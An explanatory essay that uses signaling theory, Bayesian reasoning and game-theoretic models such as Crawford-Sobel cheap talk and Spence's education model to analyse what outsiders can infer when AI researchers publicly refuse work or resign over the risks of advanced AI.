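# Expert refusal as a costly signal of private risk information

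## Why outsiders cannot simply take an insider's warning at its word

An expert refusal occurs when a specialist declines, stops or leaves a piece of work because of its danger, and says so publicly. Engineers and weapons scientists have done this for decades, and researchers at companies building advanced AI now do it too. Voters, journalists, legislators and other outsiders then have to work out what they can infer about the danger from the refusal. Economists study such problems in signaling theory, which covers the words and actions that can convey one party's knowledge to another who has to make a decision but lacks that knowledge.

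*Private information* is what the researcher knows about the risk and the outsider cannot observe. AI companies hold a good deal of it because their staff work with systems that nobody else can use. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than its newest public one, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Two days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the rival company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He was writing in support of Jacob Coxon,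 a colleague who had just announced his resignation over the same fear.

An outsider has no way to test these judgments, and people with very different interests make them in the same words. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic alongside university professors as signatories of a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A chief executive, unlike a professor with no company, might profit from the rules that such a statement encourages, but the wording does not reveal why any of them signed it.

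An insider can convey a risk through cheap talk, hard evidence or a costly signal. *Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that outsiders cannot check. Hubinger's figure is close to cheap talk, however sincerely he believes it. *Hard evidence* means documents, data or demonstrations that outsiders can check for themselves, such as the mathematical proof, which a mathematician can go through without access to the model that wrote it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, distinguishes the two formally. In cheap talk the speaker can send any message whatever the truth, while the hard evidence a speaker can produce depends on the truth. A *costly signal* is an observable act requiring a sacrifice that is worthwhile only for people with certain beliefs or qualities. The sacrifice may vary with what the sender knows or is, as when a weak student finds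 a degree harder to earn than a strong one does. It may also be the same for every sender, a case that Kartik (2005) analyzes as burned money in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*.

A researcher can refuse by turning down a job, declining a particular task while keeping the job, or resigning, and a group can stop work together. Signing a statement is a milder step. The open letter on pacing AI development that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed in July 2026 did not require anyone to stop working, so it is closer to talk. A refusal can inform outsiders about the danger even if the employer fills the vacancy at once and the work continues at full speed.

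### How far a warning should move an outsider

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step from hearing a warning to believing in the danger. In its odds form it reads:

odds of danger after the warning = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system a lab is about to train is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. A researcher at the lab then publicly warns that it is dangerous. The outsider estimates an 80 percent chance that this researcher would give the warning if the system were dangerous, and a 40 percent chance if it were not, since some people are prone to worry and a few enjoy the attention. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the probability of danger rises from 20 to 33 percent.

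The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how often the researcher would give it if the system were safe (40 percent) as well as if it were dangerous (80 percent). If the lab rewarded alarming statements, so that the researcher would issue the warning 80 percent of the time in either case, the ratio would fall to 1 and the outsider's estimate of the danger should stay at 20 percent, however vivid the warning. The ratio would also be 1 for a researcher who sincerely thought any new system dangerous, because the warning would not help outsiders judge this one.

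An outsider can guess at such percentages from a speaker's character. But speakers who know that others are listening for warnings will choose their words for effect, and listeners know this. Working out what words can convey then takes a little game theory.

### Crawford and Sobel's model of free talk

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much a better-informed sender can convey to a receiver whose interests differ. Teachers usually present a simple version that needs only school algebra, and an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture derives it line by line.

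The sender sees the severity of the risk from a new AI system, *t*, which is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver is an outsider who knows only that every value of *t* is equally likely, and who must choose a level of restraint, *y*. The outsider wants restraint to match the risk and suffers a loss of (*y* − *t*)². The sender's loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so the sender always wants restraint to be higher than the outsider's ideal by a fixed amount *b*, the sender's bias. Both know *b*.

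The outsider's best reply to a message is the average of *t* over all the cases in which the sender would send it. If outsiders believed every report of *t*, senders would gain by exaggerating. With a bias of 0.1, a sender who saw 0.5 would do better to report 0.6, since a believed report of 0.6 brings restraint of 0.6. Outsiders can work this out too, so they don't take reports of *t* as exact. Outsiders can also ignore every message. The sender then has no reason to choose words carefully, so outsiders are justified in ignoring the messages. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

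A rougher kind of talk can survive between these extremes. Let the sender say only "low" or "high," depending on whether *t* falls below or above a cutoff *c*. On hearing "low," the outsider averages over the range from 0 to *c* and chooses *c*/2. On hearing "high," the outsider chooses (1 + *c*)/2. A sender who sees exactly *c* must have no preference between the two words, because otherwise senders just to one side of the cutoff would switch. That sender's ideal restraint is *c* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two replies:

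*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], and so *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. A sender at the cutoff would like restraint of 0.4, which is equally far from the two available replies, 0.15 and 0.65. The cutoff falls as the bias grows and reaches 0 when *b* = 1/4. At that point no cases are left to report as "low", and no informative equilibrium exists for that bias or any larger one.

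A richer vocabulary would not help the sender whose bias is 0.1. The same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. Three intervals would have to be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 long, which add up to more than the whole range. With a bias of 0.05, three intervals would fit. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in general, the sender reveals only which interval contains the state, and that talk becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences grow more alike.

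Even a rough message helps the outsider. When the speaker is known to favor restraint, with a bias of 0.1, hearing only "low" or "high" removes 63 percent of the outsider's expected squared error. Reassurance changes the outsider's best guess more than a warning does. "Low" drops it from 0.5 to 0.15, while "high" raises it only to 0.65. If the speaker instead wants restraint 0.1 below the outsider's ideal, the cutoff between "low" and "high" moves by symmetry to 0.7, and a warning raises the guess to 0.85. The same warning therefore moves the guess more than twice as far when it comes from someone who would rather not give it.

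### Whether AI warnings are marketing

For AI, *b* is how much more restraint or alarm a speaker wants than outsiders would want if they knew what the speaker knows. In the model, everyone knows this number, but people arguing over AI companies disagree about its size and even about whether it is positive or negative.

Critics have said for years that AI companies gain from alarm. When the 2023 extinction statement appeared, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm," according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it a form of bluffing, though he told the magazine that most of the signatories meant well. The charge returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI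 development. He told CBS News that the technology's exponential growth was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Within days, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) described existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department and the company's talk of slowing the frontier as a moat against competitors.

The suspicion that a company's warnings are self-serving combines two accusations, which predict different behavior. If the warnings are advertising ("our product is powerful enough to be frightening"), the company should want public fear without regulation. If they are a bid for favorable regulation, it should want rules that burden others more. Axios quotes a complaint that fits the advertising explanation. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that technology companies have long put out one message while paying lobbyists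 to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed outside evaluators embedded in every leading lab, a common regime for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that all of this regulation benefits Anthropic, and that Amodei wants the government to require every lab to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but says that readers who already trust Amodei will find responsible leadership in his essay, while those who take him for a huckster will find more of the same. In the model, this means that readers of Amodei's essay bring their own *b*, which the essay cannot correct.

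Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, citing a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also shows that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

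This is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of what the labs have found. A person who gave the same warning in 2013 cannot have based it on systems built in 2026. If he would have repeated it whatever those systems were like, his repeating it is almost no evidence about them (a likelihood ratio near 1). The surveyed academics present a similar difficulty because, although they have no stake in a company, most of them have no inside access either. Sincerity also doesn't answer Karpf's objection, since a frightened executive can still prefer the remedy that suits the firm.

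### Investors and regulators as two audiences

AI companies usually speak to several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that adding a second audience can raise or lower a statement's credibility. Their model has a sender who knows which of two states is true and two receivers who each act on what they believe. Private talk with one receiver can be honest only if, in both states, the sender gains from that receiver knowing the truth, whereas public talk requires only that the sender's combined gain from both receivers be positive in each state.

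The table gives invented figures for a company that addresses investors and regulators. Each entry is what the company gains or loses when one of these audiences believes the truth about its technology instead of the opposite.

| True state | Investors | Regulators | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Safe | +3 | −2 | +1 |

Here investors pay more for a safe technology, so in private the company would always tell them its technology is safe. It would always tell regulators the technology is dangerous, because they respond to danger with rules that hold back its rivals. Neither audience could therefore believe a private claim. When the company speaks publicly, both audiences hear the same claim, and a lie would lose it more with one audience than it gained with the other. This is true whether the technology is safe or dangerous, so the company does best to tell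 the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

The result depends on investors disliking danger. If they see danger as proof of power, which is the assumption behind the advertising charge, the investor column becomes +3 and −2, and the total for a safe technology becomes −4. The company would then claim danger whatever the truth, and its public warnings would convey no information. The presence of one audience can also prevent honest communication with another. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that can speak credibly to the capital market but would always try to discourage a rival from entering its market. If the firm cares more about investors, the rival learns something from its public statements, but if it cares more about the rival, investors lose the honest information they could have had in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this second case subversion.

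Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 gives some idea of how the company expects investors to take such warnings. In it, the company warns them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The section on risk factors runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Length by itself is weak evidence. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words, and a company that omits a material risk from such a document invites lawsuits, while adding another paragraph of warning has almost no downside.

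How much the filing emphasizes risk may be more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic does not expect fear to sell shares, which counts against the idea that its warnings are advertising and puts the company closer to the table as printed. In that case, an outsider who read only the filing would also be less worried than one who read only Amodei's essay.

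The regulators' column is also in doubt. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, reported that President Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters the United States could not pause because China would not. A company may still have issued a warning to seek favorable rules, even if it failed to get them. But if a company expects both audiences to punish a warning, both entries in the "dangerous" row turn negative, and a company that cared only about money and rules would offer reassurance whatever the truth. If a company with these expectations warned anyway, the warning would need some other explanation, such as concern about the outcome itself or fear of later blame.

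### When free words still deserve belief

Talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a job applicant, Sally, whose prospective employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, the employer can believe what she says about her ability, because a mistake would hurt them both. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Farrell and Rabin suggest that sensible listeners start from the ordinary meaning of what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts.

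An AI researcher shares at least one interest with the public, since a catastrophe that killed everyone else would kill the researcher too. That is a reason to listen, but people who all want to survive can still disagree about how much risk is worth running for a cure for cancer, a national lead over China or a fortune in shares. The researcher's *b* depends on how the researcher weighs that risk against such gains.

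Concern for reputation can help keep advisers honest when their interests differ from their listeners'. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, ran an experiment in which a leader privately learned about the returns to a joint venture and advised followers whether to invest. Investment was often better for the leader than for the followers. To protect their credibility, leaders passed up occasions when advising investment might have earned them more. Yet concern for reputation can also keep people quiet. A scientist may delay or soften a startling result because reporting it early could make others less likely to trust later reports.

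Reputation can keep a speaker honest only if others can later check the claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats unverifiable talk and verifiable disclosure as the two extremes of a continuum, and a claim moves toward the verifiable end as a lie becomes more likely to be exposed. If a researcher says that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of network, others can test the claim once the model is out. But a forecast that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years can't be tested in a way that would embarrass the researcher who made it. Survival is the more likely outcome under that forecast, so it would not discredit the researcher, and if everyone died, no one would be left to judge the forecast. Karpf looks for a test that can be applied now, in what Amodei has been willing to give up so far: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

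## How giving something up can make a warning credible

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives economists' standard account of why a sacrifice can persuade people when words fail. Spence asked how employers could tell able applicants from less able ones when every applicant has reason to claim ability. Most people look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest applications, but Spence argued that what applicants give up to earn a credential can take the place of that reputation. A researcher who resigns over a danger is in much the same position as a job seeker, since few people do so more than once.

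### Spence's model of education

In Spence's example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and able workers are worth 2. Schooling teaches them nothing useful. Counting fees, effort and tedium, an amount of schooling *y* costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2. The employer can see schooling but not ability, so it pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Workers therefore choose either exactly *y*\* of schooling or none.

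A less able worker skips school if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is more than 1. An able worker attends if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's belief about graduates proves correct.

Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 units does not improve the sorting and only makes able workers get more education for the same wage. Sorting also requires that a suitable amount of education be available. Spence pointed out that if schools sold education only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not set able workers apart, and three would cost them more than the higher wage was worth.

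The example depends on schooling costing able workers less. If it cost everyone *y*, any requirement worth meeting for an able worker would be worth meeting for the rest. Theorists have since generalized this assumption as the *single-crossing condition*, which Sobel (2007) states formally in *Signaling Games*. If one type of sender finds a larger signal and the response it brings at least as good as a smaller signal and its response, then every higher type must strictly prefer the larger signal and its response. The condition gets its name from a graph on which a curve for each type joins the combinations of signal and response that the type likes equally well. The curves of any two types cross at most once.

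The condition compares what a sender gives up by signaling with how much the sender values the response. It can hold because higher types give up less, as in Spence's example, or because they value the response more.

### When everyone pays the same price

Two researchers with the same salary and shares give up the same amount by resigning, whatever they believe about the danger. But the one who thinks disaster is likely has more to gain from alerting people, or from having no part in the work. A resignation can therefore signal belief because researchers differ in what they gain from it, whereas a degree in Spence's model signals ability because it is harder for less able students to earn.

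Biologists use the same distinction to explain why hungry chicks beg harder than well-fed ones. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "differential cost" models with "differential benefit" models, in which begging costs every chick the same but a hungry chick gains more from the extra food.

A researcher's belief about the risk can also affect how much they think they are giving up. Shares are worthless after a catastrophe, so someone who puts the chance of one at 20 percent might value $1 million in shares at $800,000, while someone who puts it at 2 percent would value them at $980,000. That difference is small compared with the tenfold difference in their estimates of the risk, so it does little harm to assume that both give up the same amount.

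Burned money is the purest case of an equal sacrifice, because it destroys value for the sender and does nothing else. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) adds it to Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the informed party publicly destroy money as well as talk. The sender in the earlier example, who always wants restraint 0.1 higher than the outsider's ideal, could convey only "low" or "high" with words. *An Optimal Signaling Equilibrium* (Karamychev and Visser, 2011) derives how much this sender must burn to reveal the risk exactly. The amount is twice the bias times the risk, or 0.2*t*, in the same units as the sender's squared loss.

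A sender who has seen a risk of 0.5 burns 0.1 and gets restraint of 0.5. That is 0.1 short of what the sender wants, so the total loss is 0.1 + 0.1², or 0.11. By burning 0.12 instead, the sender could pass for someone who had seen a risk of 0.6 and get exactly the desired restraint, but the loss would be 0.12, so the sender no longer gains by exaggerating. Burning 0.12 adds the same amount to every sender's loss, but those who have seen a greater risk care more about getting stronger restraint.

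Averaged over all levels of risk, this sender does worse by burning money to reveal the exact risk (a loss of 0.11) than if no communication is possible (about 0.09) or by saying "low" or "high" for free (0.04). Karamychev and Visser proved that senders who could choose a strategy before learning the risk would never choose to reveal it perfectly by burning money. In the simple version of the model, they would burn nothing unless words alone could convey at least three grades of risk. Subjects in a laboratory experiment that they cite also preferred free words until interests diverged. But a researcher usually decides after learning the risk. A sender who has seen the maximum risk of 1 loses 0.21 by burning money and 0.36 if no communication is possible, so the people with the worst news have the most reason to burn money.

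Austen-Smith and Banks also claimed that burned money could add a range of fully revealed risks to any cheap-talk outcome without reducing the number of distinct messages. Kartik (2006), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found a term missing from their derivation. The claim holds in the simple version used here, but in general adding that range may reduce the number of messages by one. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that burned money can reveal everything.

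Kartik further proved that, except in knife-edge cases, the option to burn money makes a sender's words influential only where they could have been influential without it. In the simple version of the model, words have no influence once the sender's bias reaches 1/4. Outsiders can still learn from how much such a sender burns, but they learn nothing more from what the sender says. So if outsiders regard a researcher as strongly biased toward restraint, they may learn something from the size of the sacrifice but nothing more from the resignation letter. Kartik also showed that when senders can burn only a tiny amount, as with a researcher who has almost nothing to lose, the outcomes are close to those of talk alone.

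### The price at which a researcher refuses

In these models, the sender chooses how much to give up. A researcher usually can't, because pay and contracts fix what leaving would cost. The only choice is whether to leave, which makes the signal coarse. Chicks' begging may also be a coarse signal, even though they can vary it continuously. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, found that posture and calling together removed less than 5 percent of the uncertainty about how long starling chicks had gone without food. Begging reliably distinguished only the extremes of hunger.

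A simple model shows what outsiders can learn from a yes-or-no choice. Let *p* be the probability that the researcher gives to disaster, and *C* the cost of refusing. If the danger is real, refusing is worth *G* to the researcher, who may value swaying other people, not taking part, or both. If the danger is not real, refusing brings no gain. The researcher refuses when the expected gain covers the cost:

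*pG* ≥ *C*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *C*/*G*

A refusal therefore reveals that the researcher's *p* is at least *C*/*G*.

Suppose *G* is $10 million. A worried researcher puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent, so refusing is worth $2 million. An unworried colleague puts it at 2 percent, so refusing is worth $0.2 million.

| Cost of refusing | Worried researcher (20%) | Unworried researcher (2%) | What outsiders learn |
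|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $0.2m | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |
| Between $0.2m and $2m | Refuses | Stays | Which of the two beliefs the researcher holds |
| More than $2m | Stays | Stays | Nothing |

In the middle row the two researchers act differently, which economists call *separating*. In the other rows they act alike, or *pool*. A larger sacrifice is not always more informative. Giving up $1.9 million identifies the worried researcher no better than giving up $0.3 million, just as a tougher requirement in Spence's model does not improve the sorting. At $3 million the worried researcher also stays, so the choice no longer shows which researcher is worried.

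Real researchers' beliefs vary by degree, so a refusal at a higher price is stronger evidence, but it is also rarer. Suppose an outsider thinks that a researcher's *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 percent. A refusal that costs $1 million shows that *p* is at least 10 percent, and one that costs $1.9 million shows that it is at least 19 percent. But only one researcher in twenty would refuse at the higher price, and the outsider could not tell the other nineteen apart, though some are almost as worried. On average, seeing whether the researcher refuses reduces the outsider's squared error about *p* by 75 percent when the price is $1 million, and by 14 percent when it is $1.9 million.

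Outsiders can't observe *G* either. A third researcher might also put the chance of disaster at 2 percent but care ten times as much about it, so that *G* is $100 million. Refusing would then be worth $2 million to this researcher, the same as to the worried one. Because a refusal is evidence about *p* times *G*, an outsider who wants to know *p* has to estimate how much the researcher cares. The researcher's sacrifices for other causes might help with that estimate.

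The price that keeps the signal honest is the one an unworried researcher would have to pay. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues make the corresponding point about chicks. According to recent theory, begging can be honest without costing the honest chick anything, provided that a chick who exaggerated would lose more than it gained. In their experiment they made some starling chicks beg much longer than their nestmates for the same amount of food over two days. They found no significant effect on any of 14 physiological markers. (They did not test whether noisy begging attracts predators.)

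A worried researcher who moves directly to an equally good job at a safety institute may still send an informative signal, if the institute would have rejected a colleague who did not share the worry. If any competent researcher could have had the job, outsiders learn little from the refusal. It therefore helps to ask what someone who did not believe in the danger would have given up by taking the same step.

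### Speaking out without leaving

The model so far assumes that a researcher who does not refuse does nothing, but researchers can also stay in their jobs and warn the public. If refusing works only by persuading people, *G* should count only the persuasion it adds beyond what the researcher could achieve by speaking out while employed.

Being able to warn without leaving can greatly weaken the reason to leave. Suppose the whole $10 million benefit of leaving comes from persuasion, and a warning from a serving employee would achieve $9 million of it. Leaving then adds only $1 million. The worried researcher would give up at most $0.2 million for that and the unworried one at most $0.02 million, so if leaving costs $1 million, both stay. A researcher would leave at that cost purely to persuade only if they were certain of disaster or expected resigning to persuade people much better than words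 do.

Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) says that a person thinking of resigning should ask, among other things, what they could "actually block, document, or escalate" by staying. It concludes that voice is currently more effective than exit. A researcher who agreed would leave only if they had a high *p*, little to lose by leaving, or a motive other than persuasion.

A threat to resign falls between speaking and leaving. *Owning What Can Quit* (2026) models the editorial boards of academic journals, which sometimes threaten to resign over a decision by the owner. A board that publicly pledges to resign and then backs down incurs a penalty, *d*. The pledge therefore raises by *d* the loss the board is willing to accept from leaving. The pledge is informative because a board that would not carry it out incurs *d* if the owner doesn't give in.

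Suppose, in the example where *G* is $10 million, that a researcher who threatens to leave and then backs down loses $0.5 million. After making the threat, the worried researcher would leave if it cost up to $2.5 million, and the unworried one would leave if it cost up to $0.7 million. If leaving costs $1 million, the unworried researcher would back down and lose the $0.5 million, so they have good reason not to make the threat if the employer is likely to test it. An employer or an outsider could then learn who is worried before anyone leaves.

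The same paper predicts that pressure succeeds when it is public and collective and comes before any resignation. It also predicts that owners will reverse course after a resignation only where they have little to gain from the disputed decision. If the same holds in other workplaces, outsiders will see no resignation when a public threat works. The refusals they do see will come disproportionately from disputes in which threats failed or the researcher thought threats would be useless.

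### When outsiders ignore refusals

A researcher who refuses in order to persuade must expect to persuade someone. Suppose $9 million of the $10 million comes from persuading others, $1 million comes from not taking part, and leaving costs $1 million.

If outsiders take refusals seriously, the worried researcher leaves, since 20 percent of $10 million is more than the cost of leaving. The unworried one stays, so only worried researchers refuse, and outsiders are right to take refusals seriously.

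If outsiders ignore refusals, the only remaining benefit of refusing is the $1 million for not taking part. That is worth $0.2 million to the worried researcher, too little to justify leaving. Neither researcher then refuses, so outsiders never see a case that might change their minds. Outsiders' belief or disbelief in refusals can therefore sustain itself, even with the same researchers and the same danger. Spence found the same problem in hiring. If an employer expects so much schooling that no applicant gets it, the employer never meets a graduate who could prove the expectation wrong.

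Game theorists have proposed rules for interpreting an unexpected act. Under one of them, the *intuitive criterion*, observers dismiss the possibility that the act came from someone who could not gain from it however others responded. The unworried researcher would give up $1 million by refusing, for something worth at most $0.2 million even if everyone listened. Outsiders who follow the rule should therefore conclude that a researcher who unexpectedly refuses is worried. If researchers expect outsiders to reason this way, the worried one will refuse, and outsiders will not keep disbelieving refusals.

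Against a determined skeptic, this argument is only as good as the estimates of *G* and *C*. Some people gain from public alarm whatever they believe about the danger, and an outsider who suspects that a refuser is one of them can keep doubting the warning without being illogical.

### Leaving to avoid taking part

A researcher who leaves to avoid complicity does not need anyone to believe the warning. If the whole $10 million were the value of not taking part, the worried researcher would still give up as much as $2 million to leave, even if outsiders ignored the act and the employer found a replacement by the next morning. Spence similarly argued that employers can learn from a student's choice of degree even if the student does not think of it as a signal.

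A refusal on grounds of conscience is in one respect stronger evidence than a refusal meant to persuade an audience. The refuser has no strategic reason to exaggerate, and the refusal does not depend on anyone listening. Speaking out while employed is no substitute for refusing, since the researcher would still be doing the work.

Conscience can also make a refusal less informative about *p*. Marginal Revolution presents the objection that people who resign put their own purity above outcomes, along with the philosopher Bernard Williams's reply that good people have deep moral commitments that sometimes require resignation. Such a commitment may not respond much to probabilities. In the model, a person who would not accept even a 0.1 percent chance of contributing to a disaster has a very large *G*, so the threshold *C*/*G* is close to zero. If a pacifist who would leave any weapons program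 resigns, outsiders learn nothing about whether this weapon is unusually dangerous. They learn more when a researcher who has worked on risky systems for years, and defended doing so, decides that the next one is too risky.

### Lost pay, influence and status

The model represents everything a researcher gives up as a single dollar amount. Pay, influence and status can each be converted into dollars in principle, but giving up each one reveals something different.

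Lost pay shows how strong the researcher's concern is, which is *pG* in the model. It is the easiest loss to compare between people, though a sum that would ruin a junior researcher may hardly matter to a colleague who has already sold $50 million in shares. Its timing also matters. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes sunk costs, which a sender has already paid, from installment costs, which fall due later. Shares that a researcher forfeits on the day of leaving are sunk. Future salary is closer to an installment cost, and the researcher may not bear all of it. Someone who finds equally well-paid work after three months has lost three months' pay, however large the reported loss was. Outsiders who judge the sacrifice on the day of the resignation have to guess how much salary the researcher will end up losing.

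Lost influence shows something about the employer as the researcher sees it. Let *V* be what the researcher could achieve by working from the inside if the danger is real. The researcher now refuses when

*p*(*G* − *V*) ≥ *C*

With *p* at 20 percent, *G* at $10 million and *C* at $1 million, that requires *V* to be no more than $5 million. Outsiders who already know that the researcher is worried can infer from the departure that the researcher expects to do at most half as much good by staying as by leaving. They can take this as a sign that internal channels are not working, although the channels may be failing only this researcher, who could have lost an argument that a more persuasive colleague would have won.

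If *V* is larger than *G*, quitting no longer shows that the researcher thinks disaster is likely. The more likely the researcher thinks it is, the stronger the reason to stay and try to prevent it. *Quitting in Protest* reaches a related result in a model of civil servants under a president whose policies they dislike. Some quit to avoid implicating themselves, but moderates are the most likely to leave. Officials with more extreme views may stay in the hope of shaping policy under the next president. Likewise, the researcher at an AI company who most fears the next system may be the least willing to give up a say in how the company builds it.

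A researcher with no say gives up no influence by leaving, so their departure does not show that internal channels have failed. Staying does not show that they are content, either. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, people who remain loyal do so because they are powerless to do anything else.

Lost status is the hardest of these losses to measure because it depends on whose esteem the researcher values. A researcher whose friends and professional standing all come from the company may lose a great deal by denouncing it. Another, whose friends already think the company reckless, may be better liked after leaving, which offsets some or all of the status lost inside the company. If a researcher gives up little by leaving because their friends approve, an outsider learns about those friends but little about the system. Status lost among people whose respect the researcher spent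 years earning and still wants is more like lost pay, and an outsider can reasonably count it toward *C*.

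## Why expertise and inside access make a refusal more informative

Suppose outsiders know exactly what a researcher gave up by refusing, and are certain that nobody would give up so much without believing in the danger. They have still learned only what the researcher believes, and honest people are often wrong. *Inferring and Explaining*, a philosophy textbook, treats accepting someone's word as two inferences. Listeners first infer from the words that the speaker sincerely believes them, and then infer from that belief that the speaker knows what they are talking about. A sacrifice supports the first inference but does not make the belief accurate.

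*Assessing the Believability of Evidence* (2016), a textbook chapter for intelligence analysts, warns against treating an informant's competence as evidence of credibility, since neither entails the other. When a researcher gives up a fortune by refusing, outsiders are tempted to make the opposite mistake. They conclude that the researcher is honest, then treat that honesty as evidence of knowledge.

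Friedrich Nietzsche denied that a martyr's death lends any support to the truth of a cause, and thought that religious martyrdom had misled people for centuries by giving even empty sects an honorable name. He had a point, since many religions with conflicting doctrines have martyrs, and a good number of those martyrs must have died for something false.

How much a sacrifice tells us depends on who makes it and what that person could observe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and color of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. If he then bet his house on the color of the next car, he would show that he was sincere, but his guess would still give you no reason to believe it. The same bet from a man with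 good eyesight and a clear view of the road would be strong evidence, because your only remaining doubt was whether he was sincere.

### How much an insider's refusal adds

In *Knowledge, probability, and credibility*, Schum (1989) treated the evaluation of a human source as a cascaded inference, a chain of steps to which Bayes' rule can be applied. The same method works for a refusal.

Take a researcher at a lab that is about to train a new system. If the system is dangerous, there is an 80 percent chance that what the researcher sees will make them concerned. If it is not dangerous, the chance is 20 percent. Most concerned people carry on working, so let 10 percent of them refuse. One percent of people who are not concerned also refuse, for reasons of their own, and give the danger as their reason. The chance that this researcher refuses is then:

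if the danger is real: 80% × 10% + 20% × 1% = 8.2%

if it is not: 20% × 10% + 80% × 1% = 2.8%

The likelihood ratio is 8.2/2.8, or about 2.9, so an outsider who put the chance of danger at 10 percent should raise it to about 25 percent.

A layperson, such as an accountant, might turn down a job at the lab over the same fear and give up just as much. The accountant has a vague impression from the news and becomes concerned 55 percent of the time if the danger is real and 45 percent if it is not. With the same rates of refusal, the ratio is about 1.2, and the outsider's estimate rises from 10 to about 12 percent.

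A larger sacrifice can make either refusal more convincing if it discourages unconcerned people more than concerned ones. The table shows how large this effect can be.

| How often concerned people refuse, compared with others | Insider's ratio | Estimate after insider refuses | Layperson's ratio | Estimate after layperson refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 2 times as often | 1.5 | 14% | 1.07 | 11% |
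| 10 times as often | 2.9 | 25% | 1.18 | 12% |
| 100 times as often | 3.9 | 30% | 1.22 | 12% |
| Only concerned people refuse | 4 | 31% | 1.22 | 12% |

At best, a refusal proves that the inside researcher is concerned. The researcher is four times as likely to be concerned when the danger is real (80 percent) as when it is not (20 percent), so the likelihood ratio for the refusal cannot exceed 4. For the accountant, a layperson, the limit is 55/45, or 1.22. A greater sacrifice cannot raise either limit.

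Better information can raise the outsider's estimate further than a bigger sacrifice can. If the insider's chances of concern were 95 and 5 percent, and concerned people were still only ten times as likely to refuse as others, the ratio would be 6.6 and the outsider's estimate would rise to 42 percent. With the original insider, even perfect proof of sincerity would justify an estimate of only 31 percent.

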